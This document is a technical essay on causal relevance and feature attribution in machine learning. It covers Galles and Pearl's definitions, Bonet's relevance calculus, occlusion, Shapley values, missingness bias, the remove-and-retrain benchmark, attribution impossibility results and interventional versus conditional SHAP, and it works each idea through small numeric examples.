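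Galles and Pearl argue that the problem is not just a matter of small and large changes. They replace w with four yes-or-no variables, one for each of its values, and set y to 1 when the variable for 2 or the variable for 3 is on and the other two are off. Changing x alone still has no effect on y. But their Definition 13 also requires us to try holding other variables fixed. If u2 is 1 and we hold the variable for 2 off, setting x to 0 leaves all four variables off, so y is 0. Setting x to 1 turns on the variable for 3, so y becomes 1. x is therefore relevant to y under Definition 13, and only the first version of the example works.

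We could also write w as two binary digits, where the first copies u2, the second copies x, and y equals the first. Nothing then violates transitivity, because x changes only the second digit and y depends only on the first. The verdict on x therefore depends on how we divide up the step between x and y. If a researcher finds that an input changes a layer of a network, and that changing the layer changes the output, the two findings may involve different parts of the layer. She would still have to test whether the input changes the output.

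The failure of transitivity also limits what a causal graph can represent. The graph for the first version has arrows from x to w and from w to y, so it contains a path from x to y even though x is irrelevant to y. Removing either arrow would omit a real effect, so no graph can represent all the relevances and irrelevances of this model exactly.

### The mistake in right-decomposition

In the proof of Theorem 14, Galles and Pearl write only that right-decomposition holds trivially. For probabilities it does, because if the joint probabilities of Y and W stay the same, so do the probabilities of each. The deterministic rule looks just as safe, but it fails in a model with these equations:

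W = U
Y = X AND (W XOR U)

Here W XOR U is 1 when W and U differ, X can be set to 0 or 1, and U is a background variable. W copies U, so Y is always 0 unless someone intervenes on W. Changing X alone therefore changes neither W nor Y. But if we set W to 1 when U is 0, Y equals X, so X matters.

The problem comes from which variables we can hold fixed. When we ask whether X is irrelevant to Y and W together, we leave W free because it is one of the outcomes. When we ask whether X is irrelevant to Y alone, W becomes part of the context, and the definition requires us to hold it fixed at each of its values. The second question therefore involves extra tests, so finding no effect in the first does not settle it. Galles and Pearl used this same model in their appendix to refute a different rule for probabilities.

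The mistake affects another of their results. They propose to test rules about deterministic relevance by translating them into statements about paths and checking whether those are true in all graphs. Right-decomposition passes this test even though it is false for relevance, because if Z blocks all paths from X to Y and W, it blocks all paths to each. Their proof assumes that every rule for paths except transitivity also holds for relevance.

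Pearl (2013), in *The Logic of Structure-Based Counterfactuals*, a chapter of his book *Causality*, returns to the rules for relevance and their similarity to the rules for graphs. According to Bonet, the book's 2000 edition contains a weaker rule in place of right-decomposition, but nobody had published a proof of it. The weaker rule has an extra premise:

if (X ↛ YW | Z) and (X ↛ Y | ZW), then (X ↛ Y | Z).

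The proof is easy if W is a single variable, because any context either leaves W free, so the first premise applies, or holds W fixed, so the second does. In the model above, the second premise is false, so the rule no longer leads to the wrong conclusion. The rule also completes the argument about temperature. Right-intersection shows that temperature does not affect activity and diet together, and we already know temperature does not affect activity when diet is fixed, so it does not affect activity in any context.

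Bonet states the rule for groups of variables as well, and there it fails. Suppose W consists of W1 and W2, with these equations:

W1 = U
W2 = X AND (W1 XOR U)
Y = W2

If we leave W1 and W2 free, Y is always 0. If we fix both, Y equals the value we chose for W2. X has no effect in either case, so both premises hold. But if we set W1 to differ from U and leave W2 free, Y equals X. This context fixes only part of W, while his proof covers only contexts that leave all of W free and the second premise covers only those that fix all of it.

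### Bonet's calculus

Bonet set out to build a complete system for deriving some statements about deterministic relevance from others. Such a system is sound if every statement it can prove is true in all the models it is meant to cover. It is complete if it can prove every statement that is true in all those models. He combines ordinary propositional logic with left-decomposition, strong union, the two intersection rules and the weaker form of right-decomposition, then adds three new axioms:

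- Weak transitivity: if X does not affect Y and W together, and W does not affect Y when we fix X, then X does not affect Y when we fix W.
- Linearity: suppose that fixing either of two variables, S or T, stops X from affecting Y. If neither S nor T affects the other when we fix X, then X does not affect Y at all.
- Context substitution: suppose that X does not affect Y and W together, and does not affect V when we fix Y and W. If W does not affect Y when we fix X, then X does not affect Y and V together.

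All three can also include further variables held fixed throughout. Linearity is easiest to understand in terms of paths. If fixing either S or T alone blocks every effect of X, any effect would have to pass through both, one after the other. If neither S nor T affects the other, no such path exists, so X has no effect.

Bonet divides models into three classes. In the narrowest, the causal graph has no cycles, as in an ordinary feedforward network. In the next, the graph has no cycles in any one background state, but the direction of influence may differ between states. For example, a switch might determine which of two computers copies the other, so that each affects the other in some state but they never affect each other at the same time. The widest class contains all the models that Galles and Pearl allow, including those with feedback.

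If X affects Y in a model of the narrowest class, we can infer that Y does not affect X. The copying computers are a counterexample to this inference in the second class. For the widest class, Bonet gives a model in which X2 stores a pair of values, the first copied from X1 and the second from X3. X3 copies the first value in the pair, and X4 copies the second. A change in X1 reaches X4 through X2, then X3, then X2 again. No model in the other two classes has the same pattern of relevance.

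Bonet argues that his systems for the first two classes are sound and complete. Each needs a rule of inference in addition to its axioms. For the narrowest class, the rule lets us accept a statement if it holds in every completion of our information that gives a graph without cycles. A computer can always check this because the number of completions is finite, but the rule is a shortcut for a very large axiom. For the widest class, Bonet claims only soundness.

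The problem with groups of variables affects all three systems, since the counterexample above has no cycles. Restricting the weaker rule to a single W removes that counterexample, but the completeness proof uses the rule for groups, so someone would have to check whether it still works. Bonet leaves open whether the system for the widest class is complete, whether any of his axioms follow from the others, and which ordinary axioms could replace the extra rules of inference.

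Bonet suggests using the calculus to work out a system's causal graph from experiments. For example, a finding that X affects Y when we fix Z means that the graph must contain a path from X to Y that avoids Z. A researcher can consider every graph without cycles that fits the findings so far and identify the arrows they all share. To choose between sources of further information, Bonet proposes picking the one with the lowest cost per new arrow it would establish. He does not claim that anyone could carry out this procedure efficiently.

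## How is an output attributed to the features of an input?

A doctor may want to know which parts of a scan led a model to report a tumour, and a loan applicant may want to know how much her income counted. Feature attribution methods address such questions by giving each feature an attribution score. Many remove features, but they differ in how many features they remove at once, what they replace them with and how they turn the results into scores.

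### Occlusion

In occlusion, the tester removes one feature at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to find out whether an image classifier was recognising the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. The steps are:

1. Run the classifier on the image and record its output for one class, such as "tiger cat".
2. Cover a square in the top left corner with grey and run the classifier again.
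3. Subtract the new output from the original one and store the difference at the position of the square.
4. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.

The stored differences form a heat map. Where the difference is positive, covering the region lowered the output, so the region was evidence for the class. Covering a region with a negative difference raised the output, and *Grad-CAM* (2016) suggests that such regions may contain signs of another class, such as a dog next to the cat. It also compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. The size of the square also affects what the test can find, because a small square may cover one of the cat's ears while the other ear keeps the output high, and a large square can't separate the ears from the face.

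In the running example, 2A + AB, the output is 3 when A=1 and B=1. Occlusion here replaces an input with 0. Replacing A lowers the output to 0, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 3. Replacing B lowers it to 2, so the effect of B is 1. The effects add up to 4, more than the output of 3, because replacing either input removes the 1 point that the term AB contributes, so the sum counts that point twice.

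### Removing many subsets

To find out how features work together, a tester has to remove them in combination. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so most methods try a random sample. RISE, for example, sets random parts of an image to zero. Covert and colleagues classify it as a method that scores each feature by the average output over the runs that kept that feature.

In our example, if every combination of A, B and C is equally common, this average is 2.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.25 for C. C gets a positive score even though it doesn't affect the output, because the average output is 1.25 whether we keep C or remove it. If we subtract each feature's average over the runs that removed it, the scores become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

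### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule for dividing a joint payoff in 1953. To apply it to a model, we treat the features as the players. The payoff v(S) is the model's output when the features in the set S keep their original values and all others take their replacement values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

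where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to S. The first bracket is a weight, and it has a simple interpretation. Suppose we start with every feature replaced and restore them one at a time in a random order. The weight is the probability that the features in S are exactly the ones we restore before i. So the Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when its turn comes.

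For A=1 and B=1, there are two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 1 |
| B, then A | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The averages add up to 3, the whole output. C would add nothing in any order, so its value is 0.

Shapley derived the rule from four requirements, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features present and the output with all of them replaced.
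- Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every set that contains neither, they get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets a score of 0.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

He proved that no other rule satisfies all four. We can see why by splitting our example into 2A and AB. B adds nothing to 2A, so A gets all 2 points. A and B play the same role in AB, so they must share its 1 point equally. Adding the parts gives 2.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The same argument works for any model, because we can always write the payoff as a constant plus terms like AB, each of which counts only when all its features are present.

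The null-player axiom requires a zero score only for features that add nothing to *any* set, so features that are irrelevant to a particular prediction can still get nonzero scores.

Equal sharing is a reasonable convention, but it makes the scores harder to interpret as effects. B's Shapley value is 0.5, yet flipping B never changes the output by 0.5. A tester who wants to know how the output for this input would change if B were 0 needs the leave-one-out effect, which is 1.

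LIME and gradient methods approximate the same kind of answer. If LIME fits its linear model to the outputs for all four sets of kept features and counts them equally, the best fit is −0.25 + 2.5A + 0.5B, and the coefficients of A and B are their scores. Gradient methods score each feature by its derivative. At A=1 and B=1, the derivatives are 3 for A and 1 for B, the same as the leave-one-out effects, because the output is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along a straight path from the replacement values to the actual input, then multiplies by the change in each feature, which again gives 2.5 and 0.5. These methods would not agree so closely on a more complicated model. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework in which eight methods, including occlusion, LIME, SHAP and gradients, all fit a simple function to the model around one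 input. The methods differ in which surrounding inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

### What replaces a removed feature

So far we have replaced every removed feature with 0. The table shows the scores at A=1 and B=1 when we replace removed features with other values.

| Replacement for A, B | Output with both replaced | Leave-one-out effect of A, B | Shapley value of A, B |
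|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 1 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.375, 0.375 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.89 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.255, 0.855 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The values 0.9 and 0.1 would be the averages if nine in ten applicants had A=1 and one in ten had B=1. With these replacements, B gets more credit than A. Having A=1 is common in this population, so it does little to explain why this applicant's output is higher than usual. Neither ranking is wrong, since one compares her with somebody who has neither attribute and the other with an average applicant. Replacing both inputs with 1 changes nothing, so every effect is 0. The same happens when a tester blacks out part of a scan that was already black.

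The simplest way to replace part of an image is to cover it with a grey or black patch. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant that fills the patch with random pixel values. Testers also blur the region or replace a feature with its mean.

Another option is to draw replacement values from real data and average the resulting outputs, as SHAP does. This can give a different answer from using the mean. Suppose a model accepts an applicant if 2A + AB is at least 3, and half of all applicants have B=1. For an applicant with A=1 and B=1, setting B to its mean of 0.5 lowers the total to 2.5, so the model rejects her and B seems to account for the whole decision. If we draw B from the data instead, it is 1 half the time, and she is accepted half the time, so B seems to matter less. The tester also has to decide whether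 the drawn values should be consistent with the features left unchanged, which matters when features are correlated.

A tester can also have a second model generate a plausible infill. The result looks natural, but it depends on what the generator has learned. If we remove a dog's head and leave its body, the generator may well add another dog's head. The classifier would still output "dog", so the head would seem not to matter.

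The choice of replacement colour can change an explanation a great deal. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) ran LIME on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. The explanations were almost as inconsistent as random ones. Jain and colleagues see no clear justification for preferring any of the usual replacements.

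### Inputs unlike the training data

Most classifiers were not trained on images like a photograph with a grey square in it. If adding the square lowers the output, the square may have hidden something important, or the classifier may handle such images badly. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) point out in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* that ordinary occlusion cannot distinguish between these explanations.

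In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with a constant value. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new copies of the network on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the images, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar inputs.

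They used this idea to build a benchmark called remove-and-retrain. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every image, replaced the highest-ranked ones in both the training and test images, trained five new networks and measured how far accuracy fell. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related method called guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Two methods did much better than random. Both compute many gradients on noisy copies of the image, then one averages their squares and the other takes their variance.

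Retraining deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but the tester then measures new networks instead of the one she wanted to explain. A new network can learn to use features that the original did not need. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that removing a feature may have no effect if another carries the same information. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) treats the benchmark more as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. By that measure, its replacement images from a generative network did better than zeros.

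A method may do well on the benchmark without revealing anything about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the correct label always equals the first pixel. An attribution method might correctly pick out the first pixel for some models and the second for others. If someone changes the method's output to always pick the first pixel, the output no longer contains any information about the model. But the benchmark result improves, because removing the first pixel always removes the information about the label.

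Song, Cha and Seo use this example in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented at a 2026 workshop), then look for the same effect in real images. They blurred attribution maps without using the model, which cannot add information about it, yet benchmark results improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. This seems to be because blurring makes the removed pixels cluster together. When they removed half of each bird photograph at random, accuracy after retraining was 71% if the removed pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. This casts some doubt on the two successful methods in the 2018 study, since Hooker and colleagues observed that those methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed more scattered pixels.

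Jain and colleagues studied networks without retraining them. As they blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It changed its predictions quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. They call this missingness bias. It also affects tests of an explanation that remove the top-ranked regions. ResNet-50 changed its predictions at about the same rate whether the regions came from its own explanation, another network's or a random one.

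A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so a tester can leave patches out, while a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 needs a value for every pixel. When Jain and colleagues left patches out, the transformer often kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and explanations of its predictions did better than random ones on the removal test. Training the transformer on images with missing patches made little further difference, whereas the same kind of training greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50.

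In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) find that the problem persists and is not limited to photographs. They tested models on medical images, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. In one brain scan, blacking out irrelevant regions changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. They measured the bias by comparing how often a model predicted each class before and after removing features at random. Changing the replacement value gave inconsistent results. Built-in support for missing values did not always help, and may have made the bias worse on two of the tabular datasets.

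Their own remedy leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its outputs. They fit the correction so that predictions on inputs with missing features match the original predictions on the full inputs. It often worked as well as retraining or better, with much less computation. On the brain scans, it also improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP produced. However, the scores then describe the corrected model rather than the original. The method also treats a changed prediction as an error to reduce, which is not obviously right when the missing region contained the tumour.

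Missingness bias can also help someone hide what a model does. Sridhar and colleagues cite work showing that a designer can build a model that uses race or gender without perturbation tests detecting it. Such a model can treat test inputs differently because they look unlike real ones.

### When attribution scores do no better than guessing

Even if we solved all these problems and computed the scores exactly, we might still be unable to infer from them what happens when a feature changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, the set of replacement values. Completeness is Shapley's efficiency axiom. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate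 functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Imagine a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two claims about a feature, for example that raising it slightly would raise the output or that it would lower it. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities that she decides correctly when each claim is true, in the worst case over all models that fit the claim. The theorem states that

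specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

She could do just as well without looking at the scores. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing the same claim gives 1 for one and 0 for the other.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value. It therefore doesn't apply directly to inputs that are only 0 or 1, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for features with more than a few distinct values. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about, and one training example outside that range is enough. Finally, the class of possible models must include models that behave as either claim describes near the input and follow suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and these methods work correctly for them.

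A single feature with value 1 and replacement value 0 illustrates the idea behind the proof. Each model below is linear between the points shown.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.25 | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, which is the same for all three models. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.25 increases the output of one model, decreases that of another and does not change that of the third. A score of zero is no more informative. If the output falls from 0 to −1 as the feature rises to 0.5, then returns to 0 at 1, the score is 0 even though the output is still rising at 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove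 that every combination of score and behaviour near the input occurs in some model.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem covers the worst case over all possible models, but training produces only some of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For certain baselines, the sign of the score at x=1 gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used scores to guess whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the guesses by moving each feature up and down by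 as much as a tenth of its range.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because the trained models were fairly simple. On images, every method performed close to chance.

Shapley values can still be a valid way to divide up an output despite these results. They divide the difference between the model's output at this input and its output at the baseline, and the output can vary in any way between those two points. The effect of a small change near the input is therefore a separate question, and the gradient alone is enough to answer it when the change is sufficiently small.

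For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model. The theorem does not apply to such direct tests, because they measure the outputs in question. Occlusion is one of them, but it only tests the replacement value it uses. To find out whether a feature matters anywhere within a range, a tester can try random values from that range and conclude that it matters if the output changes enough. If the feature has no effect, she will never wrongly conclude that it does. If it does have an effect, n trials detect it with a probability of

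1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the width of the range, ε is the smallest change in output that she cares about, and L limits how steeply the output can change. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, each trial has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five trials find it with a probability of 92%.

This takes many more runs when features may act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a tester needs about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%, and that this count grows exponentially with the number of features. She also has to know a value for L, because without such a limit the output could change sharply between the values she tried.

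Even a perfect direct test applies only to the model tested. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it orders every pair of features. If income and savings almost always rise together, one model may rely mostly on income and another, equally accurate, mostly on savings. Faithful rankings of the two models would then differ, so a ranking that stays the same for both must misdescribe one of them or leave the two features unranked.

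## Is what matters to the model what matters in the world?

Suppose a bank has two records of each applicant's income, from the application form (x1) and the tax return (x2). The figures always agree, and the model's output is f = x1. If we change only x2, the output stays the same. But anyone who knows x2 can predict the output exactly, and a model that used x2 instead would make the same decision about every real applicant. Whether x2 matters therefore depends on whether we care about the model's formula, the information in the data or the effect of income on repayment.

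Raskutti and colleagues sort such questions by the condition under which a feature would be irrelevant. They call each condition a null importance, after the null hypothesis in statistics, which states what it means for an effect to be absent.

### Kinds of irrelevance

Let Y be an outcome in the world, such as repayment, Xⱼ the feature being assessed and X₋ⱼ all the other features. The functional definitions involve only the model's function f, and the others involve Y. The last two columns show the result of applying each definition to the bank's two records, assuming Y equals x1 in the data.

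| Kind | Xⱼ is irrelevant if | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional, global | f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for some function g and every x | relevant | irrelevant |
| Functional, local | the same holds for all inputs near x | relevant | irrelevant |
| Functional, pointwise | ∂f/∂xⱼ = 0 at x | relevant | irrelevant |
| Marginal | I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0 | relevant | relevant |
| Conditional | I(Xⱼ; Y ∣ X₋ⱼ) = 0 | irrelevant | irrelevant |
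| Risk-based | R₋ⱼ = R | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Causal | P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every x | unknown | unknown |

I stands for mutual information, which is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. R is the lowest average error any model in a chosen class can reach with all the features, and R₋ⱼ is the lowest without Xⱼ. The causal definition is Galles and Pearl's probabilistic irrelevance with no other variables held fixed.

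Under the conditional and risk-based definitions, each record is irrelevant, because it adds nothing once we have the other. But if we dropped both, we would lose all the information they carry. We can't fill in the causal row from the data. Editing a record presumably doesn't change anyone's ability to repay, but a pay rise, which changes both records, might.

### When the definitions agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if Y is an exact, smooth function of the features and Xⱼ can still vary over a continuous range when the other features are known. The bank's records don't meet the second condition. If the model computed ½x1 + ½x2 instead, its formula would depend on both records, but each would still be conditionally irrelevant.

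Conditional and risk-based irrelevance coincide if the class of models includes the true distribution of Y given the features, and the error measure is lowest only when the model predicts that whole distribution correctly. Squared error is lowest whenever the model predicts the right average, so a feature that changes how widely Y varies, but not its average, is irrelevant under the risk-based definition. The two definitions can also differ when the class of models is too simple. Suppose X1 is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and X2 and Y both equal X1². X2 adds no information to X1, but a linear model that uses X2 can predict Y exactly, while the best linear model without it always predicts the average of Y and has a mean squared error of about 0.09.

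If an experimenter assigns Xⱼ at random, marginal and causal irrelevance coincide. Otherwise they can differ because of common causes, such as the season in the sprinkler example.

A feature can also affect the outcome yet be conditionally irrelevant. Suppose a training course raises pay, but only by raising skill. Once we know someone's skill, learning whether she took the course doesn't help us predict her pay. The course is still useful, because it raises the skill that raises pay.

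When features are independent of each other, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but even then the reverse doesn't hold. For example, if we toss two fair coins and Y is 1 when exactly one lands heads and 0 otherwise, knowing one result doesn't help us predict Y. But once we know that result, the other determines Y.

### Tests on simulated and real data

Raskutti and colleagues then simulated ten ways of generating data, each with six features of interest and twelve noise features. They ran each simulation seven times with 50, 500 and 5,000 samples. They gave the true function to methods that explain a fixed function, so that errors in a fitted model could not affect the result. Methods based on prediction error still needed fitted models. The table lists the features that separate the definitions in five of the ten cases.

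| Feature | Irrelevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of a feature that affects Y | conditional, risk-based, functional, causal | marginal |
| Early link in a causal chain | conditional, risk-based, functional | marginal, causal |
| Near-copy, where the formula uses both versions | conditional, risk-based | marginal, functional |
| Noisy square of a feature, with only linear models allowed | conditional, functional, causal | marginal, risk-based |
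| Feature that changes only the spread of Y | risk-based, functional | marginal, conditional, causal |

Correlation with Y gave high scores to the features that were noisy copies of others. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial one that has the same correlations with the other features, gave them scores of zero. When two near-identical features both entered the formula, Integrated Gradients scored both high. Leaving out one feature at a time and refitting scored both low, because the refitted model could use the remaining one instead. Neither result is an error, since Integrated Gradients targets functional relevance (whether the function depends on a feature) and refitting targets risk (expected prediction error).

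SAGE, which computes Shapley values from prediction error, performed worst on the causal chains. Early links improve the prediction when the last link is missing from the set of other features, so their average contribution is above zero. MinShap, a variant that takes the smallest contribution instead of the average, gave the early links no importance. But it also gave zero to every feature that works only in combination with another, because such a feature contributes nothing without the other.

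Two of the causal labels in the simulations look wrong. Raskutti and colleagues label the near-copies in the third row causally irrelevant, but these are terms in the equation for Y, so setting one would change Y. They also label features that behave like the two coins causally relevant, but these are irrelevant by their own definition, because setting one coin leaves the probability of Y at one half. The second label would be right only under Galles and Pearl's deterministic definition.

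One test on images compared explanations of how a small network classified ten handwritten zeros, the five it was most confident about and the five it was least confident about. Maps of the derivative at each pixel were almost blank for the confident ones, because the network's output was so close to its maximum that a tiny change to a pixel made almost no difference. Integrated Gradients still highlighted pixels in these images because it also uses derivatives along the path from a blank image. The test cannot show which map is best, since it used only ten images and the correct explanations are unknown.

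Their third study compared twelve methods on a random forest that used 300 molecular measurements to classify 461 breast tumours as one of two cancer types. MinShap gave every measurement a score of zero, probably because most had close substitutes. Among the other eleven methods, about 80% of the variation in scores reflected whether a method concentrated importance on a few measurements or spread it over many. Another 14% seemed to reflect whether a method measured functional or conditional relevance. For example, the predicted probability changed sharply with the level of the protein beta-catenin, so Integrated Gradients scored the protein highly, but knockoffs found no link to tumour type once the other measurements were known. One microRNA showed the reverse pattern. The choice of definition explains only a modest part of the disagreement here, but it could change which molecules a biologist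 studies next.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

There are two common ways to fill in the features that we remove when we compute a Shapley value. The interventional version draws the missing values from the whole population, whatever the values of the features we kept. The conditional version draws them only from people who match the applicant on those features. If S is the set of features we keep, the two payoffs are

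interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) ∣ do(X_S = x_S)]
conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) ∣ X_S = x_S]

where E is the average. For the bank's model, f = x1, let us measure income relative to the population average, so that the average of x1 is zero.

| Features kept | Interventional payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | x1 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |
| **Shapley values of x1 and x2** | x1 and 0 | x1/2 and x1/2 |

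The two versions differ only when we keep x2 alone. In the conditional version, we can then infer x1, and therefore the output, from x2. So restoring x2 adds x1 to the payoff if we restore it first and nothing if second, which averages to x1/2. This doesn't violate Shapley's null-player axiom, because x2 changes the conditional payoff even though it never changes f.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that the conditional version is a mistake. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. Income may affect savings in the world, or the two may share a cause, but the program takes each number as a separate input, so we can change one without changing the others. The interventional version therefore needs no knowledge of how features affect each other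 in the world. The theory behind SHAP called for conditional values, which its software approximated with interventional ones. In their view, the theory should have called for interventional values.

Their experiments add less than their argument because the test was circular. For linear models, they took a feature's correct score to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. The interventional version came much closer to this score, but the formula is itself the interventional Shapley value of a linear model.

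Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, as expected, because conditional values can give credit to features the model doesn't use, and changing those has no effect. An applicant who wants to know which entries on her form counted against her needs the interventional values.

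The case for conditional values is that they give the same scores to any two models whose outputs match for every real person. Suppose x1 records an applicant's sex and x2 is another field that always matches it. If a bank changes its model from f = x1 to f = x2, no decision changes, but the interventional score for sex falls to zero. The conditional score stays at x1/2. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) demonstrates the problem with a model altered to hide its dependence on sex. The altered model's interventional score for sex was zero, although it behaved much like the original on the data.

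The interventional version also runs the model on impossible combinations of inputs, such as a high income on the form and a low one on the tax return. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that this can make the scores highly misleading, even for a model that is perfectly accurate on real data.

Conditional values can also be more useful when the model is only a means of studying something else. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values share credit among correlated genes. However, interventional values did about as well when computed from a model that itself spreads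 weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours.

The interventional and conditional versions agree when features are independent. When features are dependent, a tester who wants to know what the program does with its inputs should use the interventional version and check whether the model behaves strangely on impossible combinations. A tester who suspects that the model uses a substitute for a forbidden feature should look at conditional values too. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version, so people who rely on the defaults may miss such substitutes.

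Neither the conditional nor the interventional score measures what causes the outcome. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes from a blood glucose reading and the carbohydrates a patient ate at breakfast. Breakfast has no effect on whether she has diabetes, but it raises the reading, so the best model corrects for it. With a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if her carbohydrate intake was 20, and 21% if it was 60. A large breakfast therefore gets a negative conditional score, as if it protected against diabetes. The interventional score would also be negative, because the model does use breakfast in its prediction.

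Martin and Haufe propose a third version, which measures how well a feature predicts the outcome when we *set* the other features instead of observing them. Setting the glucose reading breaks its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. That score is right about diabetes but would mislead a developer who wanted to know what the model uses. The method also needs a causal graph of the features and the outcome, which is often unavailable.

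### Changes that carry through the world

An applicant may care less about the model's inputs than about what would happen if she changed something in her life. Suppose she earns 2,000 a month, pays 900 in rent, spends 800 on other things and saves the remaining 300. The model approves anyone who saves at least 450 and ignores rent. If we change only the rent on her form, the decision stays the same. But if she moves to a flat that costs 700, she will save 500 and get the loan, so her rent matters a great deal to her because it affects how much she saves.

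*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for such knock-on effects by letting a change in one feature alter the features it causes. It splits a feature's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. For this applicant, the whole effect of rent is indirect.

The same problem affects counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what change would have led to a different decision. A standard method looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

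Loss(h(x′), y′) + Dist(x, x′),

where h is the model and y′ the decision she wants. The first term is small if x′ gets that decision, and the second is small if x′ is close to her actual input x. Because this treats every feature as separately adjustable, it might propose savings of 450 with the same income, rent and spending, which is impossible.

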